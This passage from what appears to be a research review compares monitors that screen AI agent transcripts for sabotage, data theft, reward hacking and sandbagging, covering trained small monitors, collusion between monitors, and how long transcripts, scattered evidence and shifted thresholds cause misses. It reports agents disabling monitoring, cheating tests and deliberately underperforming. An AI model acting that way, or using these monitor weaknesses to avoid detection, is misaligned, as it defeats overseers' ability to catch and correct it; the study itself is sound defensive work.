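The format of the written scores may have hurt the performance of some of these monitors. Ferrao and Kumar had untrained versions of three of the models score runs in a single pass, as Gleipnir does. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.919 this way, compared with 0.841 after Sinha and colleagues' training, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.839, compared with 0.831. Only Qwen3.5-4B did worse without training, at 0.618 compared with 0.684.

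On the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, Ferrao and Kumar varied the output format and kept everything else the same:

| Output | pAUROC@20 |
|---|---|
| Probability of "harmful", no reasoning | 0.698 |
| Probability of "harmful" after reasoning | 0.692 |
| Score from 0 to 10 after reasoning | 0.666 |
| Score from 0 to 10, no reasoning | 0.486 |

The coarseness of a ten-point scale explains little of this, because rounding the probabilities to one decimal place reduced performance by only 0.014. Ferrao and Kumar suspect that a score out of ten mixes how confident the monitor is with how serious the behaviour would be. A monitor might give a 5 to both a minor breach it is certain of and a terrible one it only slightly suspects.

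Gleipnir's training avoids the scale altogether. The teacher, Kimi K3, read each training transcript with a full definition of harmful behaviour and answered with one token. Ferrao and Kumar recorded the probability $p$ that it gave to "harmful". Gleipnir's own score is $s = \sigma(z_1 - z_0)$, where $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the raw values the model assigns to "harmful" and "benign", and $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. Training minimises

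$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log s - (1-p)\log(1-s).$$

If the teacher gives the backup run a probability of 0.8, the loss falls from 0.59 at a score of 0.6 to its minimum of 0.50 at 0.8, where the two models agree, then rises to 0.93 at 0.99. With an ordinary label of "harmful", the loss would keep falling as the score approached 1, so Gleipnir would learn nothing about how doubtful the case was. The slope of the loss with respect to $z_1 - z_0$ is $s - p$, so the correction grows with the gap between Gleipnir's score and the teacher's probability.

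Ferrao and Kumar removed the 852 transcripts where the teacher's verdict contradicted the label. They froze the base models and trained only a set of added weights, in one pass over the data. Training on a single GPU took about an hour for the 4-billion-parameter model and four and a half hours for the 27-billion-parameter one.

The teacher's probabilities helped the small model and not the large one. Over three runs each, the 4B averaged 0.792 when it learned from probabilities and 0.716 when it learned from labels. The 27B scored 0.909 and 0.904 in single runs, and on the validation set, which the researchers used to make design choices, labels worked better. The choice of base model mattered more than either target:

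| Model | pAUROC@20 | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 0.618 | 39% |
| Gleipnir 4B | 0.770 | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.890 | 80% |
| Gleipnir 27B | 0.951 | 87% |

The trained 4B model still performs much worse than the untrained 27B model. It learned a lot about the task from training, but this did not make up for its lower ability.

Gleipnir 27B's 0.951 is effectively a tie with the 0.942 of Claude Opus 4.6, because its 95% interval runs from 0.941 to 0.960. It beats its own teacher, which scores 0.908, by more than that. The lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark:

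| Benchmark | Harm in the runs | Runs | Kimi K3 | Gleipnir 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Following instructions planted in tool outputs | 1,500 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| CUA-SHADE-Arena | Sabotage and data theft while using a computer | 955 | 0.886 | 0.890 |
| IaC | Weakening the security of cloud systems | 1,443 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| MLE-Sabotage | Sabotaging machine-learning research | 148 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
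| Rogue Eval | Tampering with the code that runs a model | 1,499 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| SHADE-Arena | Sabotage and data theft with many tools | 850 | 0.574 | 0.832 |

In one task, which makes up 39% of the SHADE-Arena runs, the agent books flights for 16 conference visitors. In the harmful runs it favours one airline that costs about twice as much as the alternatives. That airline gets 97% of the tickets in a typical harmful run and 9% in a typical honest run, so counting its tickets would separate the two groups perfectly. But the user allows the agent to choose the flights it thinks best, and a file lists many of the visitors as members of that airline's loyalty programme, so a monitor could reasonably judge the bookings wasteful rather than harmful.

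Without the flights task, Gleipnir scores 0.972 and its teacher, Kimi K3, scores 0.969. Gleipnir has learned to judge about as well as Kimi K3, but there is little evidence that it judges better. Gleipnir's tie with Opus could also depend on the flights task, since SHADE-Arena counts for a sixth of the average.

### Reward hacking

The side tasks in these benchmarks are mostly sabotage and theft. Agents that cheat on the tests of their work are a more common problem, and the small monitors are much worse at detecting it. Ferrao and Kumar ran Gleipnir on programming runs by 15 agent models. The agent had cheated in 124 runs, for example by writing the expected test outputs into its program, and 1,823 runs were legitimate. For each monitor, they kept the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless runs in the six benchmarks.

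| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged | Legitimate runs flagged | pAUROC@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 4B | 2% | 0.2% | 0.283 |
| GPT-6 Luna, untrained | 7% | 0.2% | 0.610 |
| pplx-decider v1.3 | 17% | 0.7% | 0.597 |
| Gleipnir 27B | 28% | 1.1% | 0.673 |
| Kimi K3, the teacher | 53% | 6.0% | 0.652 |

Kimi K3 catches about 31 more cheating runs than Gleipnir 27B, but it also raises about 89 more false alarms. The two are about equally good at ranking the runs, so much of the difference comes from where the old threshold falls on the new data. A threshold that gave Kimi K3 a false-positive rate of 1% on one set of runs gave it 6% on another. A company that took its threshold from a benchmark could therefore get several times the false alarms it planned for.

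More than half of the cheating runs come from one problem, whose test accepts only one of several valid outputs. In these runs, the agents added the accepted output to an otherwise correct program. Gleipnir 27B flags 3% of these runs and 60% of the other 55 cheating runs. Whether adding the output is cheating depends on why the agent did it, and the agent's actions reveal little about its reason. In some legitimate runs, the agent edited the faulty test instead.

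All the low-cost monitors that Ferrao and Kumar tested also do much worse on behaviour designed to escape notice.

A far smaller model can detect reward hacking if it trains on that task and can read the agent's reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a 14-million-parameter model on a laptop in 15 hours. Their data came from Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model turns a run $\tau$ into a list of 128 numbers, $f(\tau)$. Each run also has three yes-or-no labels $R$: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it cheated, and whether its instructions told it to cheat. For every pair of runs, training minimises

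$$\left(\|f(\tau_i)-f(\tau_j)\| - \tfrac{2}{3}\|R_i-R_j\|_1\right)^2,$$

where $\|R_i-R_j\|_1$ counts the labels on which the two runs differ. A cheating run and an ordinary successful one differ on two labels, so the model learns to place them 4/3 apart. A linear classifier on the 128 numbers then gives the score.

The published comparison with a GPT-5.4 judge uses different test sets, but the paper also reports results for both models on the same 442 runs. On those runs, the small model caught 91% of the cheating runs at a 5% false-positive rate, and GPT-5.4 caught 71%. On the full 690 runs, which include runs where the agent was told to cheat but did not, the small model caught 83%.

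The small model has several advantages that it would not have in practice. It was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, attempted by the same three agent models, while GPT-5.4 had only a prompt. Terminal-Wrench also used a language model to rewrite the agents' messages in the cheating runs, to remove references to hacking. The honest runs kept their original wording, so the small model may have partly learned to recognise the rewriting.

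The small model works mainly from what the agent writes about its actions, so it would be a poor choice where that text is missing. When Belenky and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning, the share of cheating runs the small model caught fell from 83% to 9%. A new model, trained from the start on tool calls and outputs alone, caught 23%. Three frontier models together caught 44% without the reasoning in the benchmark's own tests, which used more runs.

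### What weak monitors miss

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the capability gap more directly in January 2026. It paired agents and monitors ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. The agents worked on six main tasks, such as finding election results or completing a programming exercise, and secretly tried to do one of nine side tasks, most of them short. For each pair, METR set the alarm threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate and counted the runs in which the agent completed the side task without triggering an alarm.

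METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents the relative strength of the two models as an influence on detection. METR measures strength by time horizon, roughly the length of the tasks a model can complete, given as the time a person would need. Monitors with longer horizons caught more and agents with longer horizons got away with more. When the monitor could not read the agent's reasoning, the ratio

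$$\frac{\text{time horizon of the agent}}{\text{time horizon of the monitor}}$$

went some way towards predicting how often the agent would succeed unnoticed. Part of this trend reflects the agents' skill at the side tasks, since a weak agent that fails its side task does not count as a success however poor the monitor is.

Monitors can offset some of the gap by reading the agent's reasoning. On average, the monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks without access to its reasoning and 80% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because the monitors received a summary of its reasoning.

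In the transcripts, the weakest monitors overlooked the side task completely, while stronger ones often described the odd behaviour correctly and then excused it. GPT-4o, for example, noticed that an agent had run a tool for finding security weaknesses, but accepted this as part of the assigned work. Even GPT-5 was sometimes more lenient than METR expects a person would be. Better memory would not fix these misjudgments, because the monitors already had the evidence in view.

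METR's numbers are rough. About six of the 120 honest runs determine the threshold, and most agents made little effort to be discreet. METR scored transcripts as zero when they exceeded a monitor's context window, which affected 23% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs. The trend across models is more reliable than the result for any one pair.

Some small models contain information about whether a transcript is unsafe that doesn't show up in their answers. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested guard models, which developers train to label text as safe or unsafe. They used pairs of transcripts with identical messages and actions. The transcripts in each pair differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which made one of the calls unsafe. Three guard models did no better than chance at ranking the unsafe transcript higher, but a linear readout of their activations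 ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

Jiao and Anderson then built a monitor from such readouts of a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they left unchanged. They report macro-F1, which balances missed harm against false alarms and averages the result over the safe and unsafe classes. Across six benchmarks, the readout scored 86.2 and the strongest guard model scored 62.3. But when they tested the readout on each benchmark after excluding it entirely from training, the score fell to 65.7, against 61.1 for the same guard model. The small model may contain the information needed to detect a harm, but extracting it seems to require examples of the same kind of harm, which a company rarely has for harms it has not thought of.

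### The dispute over trust

Nearly all of this evidence favours capable monitors, but a strong monitor may share the faults of the agent it monitors.

OpenAI relies mainly on its most powerful model to monitor its internal coding agents. An OpenAI employee who worked on the monitoring defended this choice in a public discussion when that model was GPT-5.4 Thinking. The employee said that the main misbehaviour OpenAI had seen was agents obsessively trying to complete the task, or to appear to have completed it, and that it had found no evidence of scheming. Several monitors, including older models, also read every run. The employee accepted that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it.

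Critics objected that the newest model was in effect monitoring itself, and that a model that began to scheme could leave its own misbehaviour out of its reports. The lack of evidence for scheming is weak reassurance, because it is based largely on those same monitors' reports. Adding older models answers part of the objection, but one critic pointed out that they are not always cheaper, since GPT-4 cost more per token than its successors. Small current models are cheap, but developers often distil them from the large ones, so they may inherit the large models' faults.

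An obsession with finishing tasks could affect a monitor's judgement. A model that would borrow a credential to get a backup running may not recognise this as misbehaviour when another model does it. The obsession would not obviously make the monitor protect the agent, though, since the monitor's own task is to find misbehaviour.

Experiments find that models are more lenient towards work they take to be their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), monitors rated the same action more favourably when the context implied that they had taken it, and the effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer use. This is a reason to present a transcript as another agent's work, even when the monitor is the same model. Leniency can also extend to related models. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly less likely to call a response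 unacceptable if it came from their own family, after correcting for each judge's strictness.

Self-preference seems too small to outweigh a large difference in ability. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the research and describes it as real but small, uneven between models, and mostly due to style. One of the studies it covers found that when questions have checkable answers, strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. Most of this research concerns judges that compare answers, though, whereas a monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm.

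Shared mistakes may be a bigger problem than favouritism. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. The effect on a pair of monitors is easy to calculate. If they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of harmful runs, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

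Suppose two monitors each miss 13 of 100 harmful runs. If their errors are independent, fewer than two runs would get past both monitors on average. With a correlation of 0.25, between four and five would. If their errors coincide completely, the second monitor adds nothing and all 13 get past both.

The figure of 0.25 comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), in which pairs of models judged whether fixed claims were true. Mixing model families lowered the correlation but did not remove the blind spot. Activation probes reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1% because they were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated. Two monitors can never share more misses than the better one makes alone, so for ordinary mistakes a more accurate second monitor may help more than one that is merely different.

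This reasoning fails if a monitor deliberately colludes with the agent. Such a monitor could be accurate on every routine run and fail on the runs that matter, and its average accuracy would hide this. Users who worry about collusion therefore need at least one monitor that is unlikely to collude, even if it is less accurate. This is a reason to run an independent weak monitor alongside a strong one and review every case that either one flags. In a cascade, where the strong monitor can dismiss the weak one's alarms, the weak monitor offers no protection against a strong one that colludes.

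### What short, staged runs can measure

Staged runs are good for comparing monitors because every monitor reads the same transcripts and the researchers know which agents had a side task. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, a fixed program checks whether the agent completed the side task, for instance by running the code it was supposed to sabotage, so the labels don't depend on a language model. This makes the results on output formats, training targets and model size fairly convincing.

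The same procedure limits how well the scores can be used to estimate recall in practice. The paper excluded runs in which the agent had a side task but failed to complete it, which removed about 49% of the runs with side tasks. A company would also want to know about failed attempts, which could be easier or harder to detect than successful ones. The side tasks are also clearly harmful by design, and the agents pursue them because a prompt told them to. The drop in recall from 87% for sabotage and theft to 28% for reward hacking suggests how much recall can vary with the kind of harm.

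The transcripts also leave out some evidence. Ferrao and Kumar found that most runs in the six benchmarks contain only tool calls and their results, without the agent's messages to the user, so they can't be used to test whether a monitor can tell if an agent reported its work honestly. If the backup run were recorded this way, a monitor couldn't see that the agent never mentioned the borrowed credential.

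Gleipnir 27B and its teacher both score 0.99 or more on four of the six benchmarks, so those four are hardly useful any longer for telling good monitors apart. SHADE-Arena is still useful for this, and transcript length already seems to matter there. Kimi K3 scores 0.663 on the shortest quarter of SHADE-Arena runs and 0.499 on the longest quarter, though even those runs are under 28,000 tokens.

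## Experiments on transcript length

Very long transcripts known to contain harm are scarce, so researchers build them. In *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program surrounded short stretches of harmful behaviour with ordinary work to make transcripts as long as real coding sessions, which often exceed 500,000 tokens. Earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went past 100,000. The harmful part stays the same while the text around it grows, so if a monitor catches less, the added text is the cause.

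### One harmful step among 800,000 tokens

The fellows built two sets of transcripts. For the first, they took a harmless Claude Code session and attached a harmful instruction to a command the agent had run. The attached instruction either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. For the second, they joined harmless Claude Code sessions to transcripts from the benchmark MonitorBench in which an agent disables a firewall. The firewall cases are subtler than the attached instructions.

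The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at several levels of reasoning effort. They used a prompt similar to the one Anthropic uses to review finished transcripts, and returned a verdict of true or false. The fellows adjusted the prompt for each model until that model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts.

With 800,000 harmless tokens in front of the firewall transcripts, the monitors missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. For example, a monitor that missed the harmful actions in 2% of the original transcripts would miss them in 4% to 60% of the longer ones. Every model missed some cases at the longer length. None caught all the attached commands in long sessions either, although those commands are obvious in short sessions.

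The position of the harmful step also affects detection. When 500,000 tokens came before the firewall transcript and 100,000 came after it, detection fell to 5% for a monitor that did not reason before answering. It fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. When the fellows moved the attached command through a session, the monitors detected it least reliably in the middle, and this effect was also stronger without reasoning.

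These models are much stronger than any that people would choose as a cheap monitor. A small monitor could still do better if its training suited the task, but the results give no reason to expect that by default.

### Reasoning, repeated checks and reminders

More reasoning usually improved recall, but GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the harmless text came first, and Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget. The usual gain from reasoning counts against single-pass monitors, which write none. Ferrao and Kumar found that an untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored about the same with and without reasoning on short transcripts, but the fellows' results suggest that this may not hold on long ones.

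Checking the same run several times also helped. The fellows cut a transcript off after an action, asked for a verdict on everything up to that point, and repeated this at later actions. More frequent checks caught more, because the harmful action was then recent at the time of at least one check. But this can only fix the position problem. At best, it makes the harmful action the last thing the monitor reads before its verdict, and in the misses after 800,000 harmless tokens, the harmful action was already almost last.

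Repeated checks also add false alarms. If each check flags 2% of harmless transcripts and the errors are independent, 20 checks flag $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, of harmless runs. The real figure should be lower, because successive checks cover almost the same text and their errors overlap. A developer would still have to set a stricter threshold.

An option that takes less compute is to insert a reminder after every tool call, telling the monitor what to look for. The fellows tried this because the models recognised the attached commands when the transcript stopped right after them. Reminders improved detection of these commands but not of the firewall cases with 300,000 harmless tokens on each side. Adding 500 reminders of 20 tokens each would lengthen a transcript by only 10,000 tokens, so they are worth trying, though they seem to help mostly where the harm is already obvious.

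The fellows also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens. One training set contained real transcripts with generated one-line attacks. Training on it greatly improved detection of the attached commands, as expected given that the two tasks are nearly the same, but the change on the firewall cases was not statistically significant. The other set contained generated logs, such as a company's spending records, and a policy on who needs approval for which purchase. Training on it helped slightly with the attached commands and made the model worse on the firewall cases. More varied logs did not help.

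The spending logs closely resemble the earlier example of an agent that pays suppliers. In this experiment, training a model to match payments to permissions did not make it better at long transcripts in general. The gain from training on the one-line attacks shows that models can classify long transcripts better than they do when only prompted, but the fellows concluded that neither set would produce a satisfactory monitor.

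### Short tests that do not predict long ones

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) varied transcript length in a different way. The monitors had to judge whether a service that holds data for several customers had included one customer's data in an answer to another. For example, the service might tell a user that the delivery address on file is 12 Mill Lane. If another customer's address would look just as plausible, a monitor can't tell from the transcript whether the address was leaked.

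Xu makes this precise with balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless runs that the monitor leaves unflagged. For any monitor that reads one transcript,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1),$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probability distributions of harmless and leaking transcripts. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. In the length test it was 0 by construction, so no monitor could do better than 50%. Seven models averaged between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns.

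To make the task solvable, Xu gave the monitors a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block the answer if the stated value differed between the runs. The value appeared in the middle of each session, with tool calls and results before and after it. Length now mattered a lot for some models. Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points by 64 turns, which left them barely above chance. The other five models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek chat model, held steady or improved by up to 9 points.

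Averaging the scores across monitors would have hidden this. If two monitors lose 39 points and five lose none, the mean falls by 11, which looks like a mild decline in all seven. The short-session scores of the two that failed gave no sign of the problem, so a developer who chooses a monitor based on short transcripts could choose one of those two.

The models are old, the sessions are synthetic, and 64 turns is short compared with a 500-step run. Xu also capped verdict-only replies at 40 tokens, which left the monitors almost no room to reason. The result is still useful because the monitors had an exact rule. The two that failed only had to find two values and compare them, so doubt about what counts as harmful can't explain their errors.

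### More text to search

At least three things can go wrong as transcripts grow, and they call for different remedies. The simplest is that the monitor must search more text for the same evidence. The firewall transcripts with harmless work in front of them come close to isolating this problem. It also appears outside monitoring. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, to isolate the effect of length. Performance still fell as the input grew, often unevenly.

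The softmax in full attention offers one possible mechanism. Suppose one token is relevant and its key scores $g$ higher than the keys of $N$ other tokens, which all score the same. The weight on the relevant token is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-g}}.$$

With $g = 12$, the weight is 0.85 among 28,000 tokens and 0.17 among 800,000. A lookup can therefore work well at one length and poorly at another, even though full attention keeps every token. This calculation doesn't predict how much recall a monitor will lose, because a real model has many heads and can learn larger differences in score. Recurrent layers have the further problems of decay and interference.

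Monitors also overlook visible evidence for reasons other than length. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, and the whole exchange was two lines long. The models averaged only 58.9%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to check whether the value suited the field raised the average to 83.8%. A monitor with a broad instruction to find harmful behaviour may therefore miss things in a long transcript that it would also have missed in a short one. A comparison across lengths, like the fellows', is needed to distinguish these misses from those caused by length.

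### Evidence spread over distant steps

The harmful actions in *Classifier Context Rot* each occupy a short section of the transcript, but the evidence in the backup run is split between the comment about renewals and the borrowed token. If a monitor notices each of $m$ necessary pieces independently with probability $q$, it notices all of them with probability $q^m$. A moderate loss on single steps can therefore become a severe one when the monitor has to connect several. With three pieces, for example, it notices all of them 73% of the time at $q = 0.9$, but only 34% of the time if length lowers $q$ to 0.7.

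Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested cases of this kind. They started from SHADE-Arena runs in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays back what the user owes to friends. They lengthened the runs with searches through emails and files, up to more than 50,000 tokens, and added one of four violations:

| Violation | What the monitor has to connect |
|---|---|
| Payment to an address one letter off | The address the user gave and the address the agent used |
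| Payment to the wrong person | The role the user named, the file that says who holds it, and the payment |
| Several payments that together exceed a limit | All of the payments |
| Payment from a budget the user ruled out | The user's restriction and the payment |

Each harmful run had a matching harmless run without the violation. Seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations rated how suspicious each run was on a scale from 1 to 5, and Yang and colleagues measured the difference between the average ratings of harmful and harmless runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference shrank almost to zero above 50,000 tokens. It fell most sharply for the misspelled address and the split payments, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model failing to connect scattered evidence. For the other two violations, the model was poor at telling harmful runs from harmless ones at every length.

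Those two weak results complicate the explanation, because both tasks also require the monitor to connect distant steps but show no comparable fall. The longer runs also differed from the shorter ones in more than length. For three of the four violations, more than half the text above 50,000 tokens was inserted, and the mix of tools had changed. Refusals also made the results harder to interpret. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge split payments in every transcript under 40,000 tokens and in at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it took the question as a request for help with money laundering.

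Neither experiment isolates the effect of distance by moving two linked steps apart while keeping the total length constant, so the evidence that distance causes misses is weaker than the evidence that added text does. Yang and colleagues' remedy was to have one model write down the relevant facts for another to judge.

### A shifted alarm threshold

In *Paranoid Monitors*, the monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones when transcripts exceeded 30,000 tokens. They did not become less suspicious as transcripts grew. Length may therefore shift a monitor's scores overall, so that a threshold set on short runs no longer suits long ones.

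A small model of the scores shows how this differs from a loss of evidence. Suppose the scores of harmless runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and those of harmful runs follow the same curve 3.45 higher. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless runs then catches 87% of harmful ones, which are the figures for Gleipnir 27B on short transcripts. Longer transcripts could change the scores in several ways:

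| Change in long transcripts | Recall at the old threshold | False-positive rate at the old threshold | Recall once the threshold again flags 1% of harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1% | 87% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 55% | 0.04% | 87% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 98% | 9% | 87% |
| Only harmful runs' scores fall by 1 | 55% | 1% | 55% |

Recall drops to 55% whether all scores fall or only the harmful runs' scores fall. If all scores fall, the monitor still ranks the runs as well as before, and the developer can recover the lost recall by setting a separate threshold for long runs. This is easy because it requires only harmless transcripts of the right length. If only the harmful runs' scores fall, no threshold helps.

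The misses in *Classifier Context Rot* could come partly from a poorly set threshold and partly from a reduced ability to tell harmful runs from harmless ones. Its monitors answered only true or false, and the paper did not measure false-positive rates precisely, so part of the lost recall might come back if the monitors gave probabilities and had a threshold for each transcript length. A new threshold would not be enough in *Paranoid Monitors*, because the monitors' scores no longer differed between harmful and harmless runs.

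Kimi K3's pAUROC@20 falls from 0.663 on the shortest quarter of SHADE-Arena runs to 0.499 on the longest, which also points to worse ranking. The metric depends only on the order of the scores within each quarter, so raising or lowering every long run's score by the same amount would not change it. But the flights task could account for some of the drop, because Kimi K3 scores only 0.391 within that task. If flights runs are longer than average, they make the longest quarter harder for a reason unrelated to memory.

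Length can also make a monitor look better than it is. Harmful runs are sometimes longer because a side task takes extra steps, so a monitor whose scores rise with length would appear to detect harm. In a test on agents that cheated at programming tasks, Ferrao and Kumar controlled for this by cutting the honest runs to lengths drawn from the cheating runs. After that, the number of tokens alone separated the two groups no better than chance. Developers who compare monitors on long transcripts need to control for length too.

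### When longer runs are easier to monitor

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents completed a hidden side task, a monitor that read their reasoning generally did better on longer runs. This suggests that concealment is harder to sustain over many steps. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports a related finding, that agents become easier to monitor as their written reasoning gets longer.

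These findings are compatible with the fellows' because the extra text is of a different kind. In the padded transcripts, the number of suspicious steps stays the same while harmless text piles up around them. In the longer runs of a misbehaving agent, much of the extra text comes from the misbehaviour, and any one slip may be enough to raise the alarm. If a run contains $k$ telling steps and the monitor notices each with probability $q$, independently, its recall is

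$$1 - (1-q)^k.$$

If a monitor notices each of $k$ telling steps independently with probability $q$, then with one such step and $q = 0.3$, recall is 30%. If the run grows and $q$ falls to 0.1, recall drops to 10% with one telling step but rises to 41% with five. If doubling the length halves $q$ and doubles $k$, recall hardly changes. The effect of length on recall therefore depends on how fast $k$ grows relative to how fast $q$ falls.

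Selection may add to the effect. A test that counts only completed side tasks leaves out the agents that gave up. Its longest runs will also tend to involve the hardest side tasks, which an agent can hardly complete without visible work, so length partly reflects how much visible work the side task required.

Cheap monitors are likely to get less of this benefit. An action-only monitor can't see the agent's reasoning, which contains many of the extra clues. An agent that oversteps once while trying to finish its task, as in the backup run, also has no long-running plan to hide, so it leaves only one or two revealing steps in a long log of otherwise legitimate work. The padded transcripts are therefore the better guide for this kind of misbehaviour.

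### Mainly recurrent monitors on longer runs

The developers of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have not published how the models' layers work, so the results at 800,000 tokens can't show how well a mostly recurrent monitor would do. The closest evidence comes from the two Gleipnir monitors and their teacher, Kimi K3, all of which are mostly recurrent. Their main tests stopped at 28,000 tokens, but Ferrao and Kumar also ran a smaller test on whole sessions of up to 99,193 tokens.

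That test uses a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Agents do engineering work on the code of a simulated AI company in up to three sessions. Each session has a new agent with no memory of the previous one. In the harmful runs, each agent also receives one step of a three-step sabotage plan. The monitors read one complete session at a time, and each used its threshold from short runs:

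| Goal of the sabotage | Harmful sessions | Flagged by Gleipnir 4B | Flagged by Gleipnir 27B | Flagged by Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling monitoring | 45 | 35 | 36 | 36 |
| Copying out a model's weights | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Gaining extra privileges | 19 | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Poisoning training data | 18 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

In the group about disabling monitoring, at least 81 of the 90 sessions were longer than any transcript in Gleipnir's training data, so its 78% to 80% recall there is encouraging. A monitor with mostly recurrent layers, trained on short transcripts, can still be of some use at several times its usual length. No monitor flagged an honest session, but the 45 honest sessions in this group are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A monitor that flags 2% of honest sessions would have about a 40% chance of flagging none of the 45.

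The sessions also have no short versions to compare with, so the test can't show how much the length reduced recall. Most of the sabotage also failed, with agents completing the whole plan in only 4 of 46 harmful runs. In the group about disabling monitoring, Gleipnir 4B scored harmful sessions 0.61 on average when their engineering work passed review and 0.83 when it did not. Competent sabotage may therefore be harder to catch than the test results suggest.

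The longest run that Ferrao and Kumar scored had 111,249 tokens. It came from their test on reward hacking, and they do not break that test's results down by length. So none of these experiments tests the verdicts of a mainly recurrent monitor on transcripts of several hundred thousand tokens, where a small memory should save the most money but also have the greatest losses.

To run such a test, a developer could take harmful runs and their harmless twins, pad both to a series of lengths, and record Gleipnir's probabilities. The harmless twins would show whether the threshold shifts with length. Moving linked steps apart while keeping the length constant would isolate the effect of distance. Running Gleipnir 27B on a thousand transcripts of 262,144 tokens would cost about $24.

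## Experiments on monitors that read summaries or running notes

If a monitor judges long transcripts poorly, a developer can shorten them before the monitor scores them. The shortened record is a compressed memory, like a recurrent state, but people can usually read it.

### Four ways to shorten a transcript

Suppose a user asks an agent to organise an office move and sets a limit of 5,000 euros at step 2. The agent pays a removal firm 1,900 euros at step 40, an electrician 1,800 euros at step 210 and a furniture shop 1,700 euros at step 390. Each payment looks reasonable, but they total 5,400 euros.

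The simplest method splits the transcript into chunks, has the monitor score each one separately, and uses the highest score for the whole run. With chunks of 100 steps, only the first payment is in the same chunk as the limit. No chunk contains more than 1,900 euros in payments, so none contains a breach.

In extract-and-evaluate monitoring, an extractor reads the whole transcript and picks out suspicious passages, and a judge then scores the run from only those passages and the user's task. The three payments look routine, so the extractor may well skip one. The judge would then see only two payments, totaling at most 3,700 euros, which is within the run's budget.

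A monitor that uses a ledger also has two stages, but the first model records every fact of certain kinds, suspicious or not. If its instructions cover limits and payments, the ledger contains the limit and all three amounts, and the judge only has to add up the amounts and compare the total with the limit.

With a running memory, a model reads one step at a time and rewrites a short set of notes after each. The judge sees the notes and the agent's next action. Before step 390, the notes should show that the agent has spent 3,700 euros of its 5,000-euro limit, so that the judge can block a payment of 1,700 euros. But the notes still contain the limit only if 388 rewrites in a row have kept it. If each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is 68%.

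| Method | Longest input, at 600 tokens per step | What the judge needs to see the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 100 steps | 60,000 tokens | No chunk contains enough |
| Extracted passages | 240,000 tokens | All three payments among the passages |
| Ledger | 240,000 tokens | Instructions that cover limits and payments |
| Running memory of 500 tokens | 1,100 tokens | A limit and a total that survive every rewrite |

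Extraction and ledgers shorten only the text that the judge reads. The first model still reads the whole transcript, so it can miss things because of length, as the monitors in *Classifier Context Rot* did.

### Scoring chunks separately

A small experiment tested chunking on 553 transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from MALT, METR's collection of agent runs. In 260 of them the agent was sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. GPT-4.1 mini, which accepts a million tokens, scored each transcript from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in chunks of 20 messages. A score above 50 counted as an alarm.

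Chunking caught many of the runs that the whole-transcript reading had missed, including about 93% of those in which the agent solved only part of a problem, 86% of those in which it imitated a weaker model, and 45% of those in which it refused to work. It barely helped with sabotage, and neither approach caught any of the 17 runs in which the agent gave up. Chunking missed only one run that the whole-transcript reading had caught. It raised no false alarms on 293 harmless runs, though its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%.

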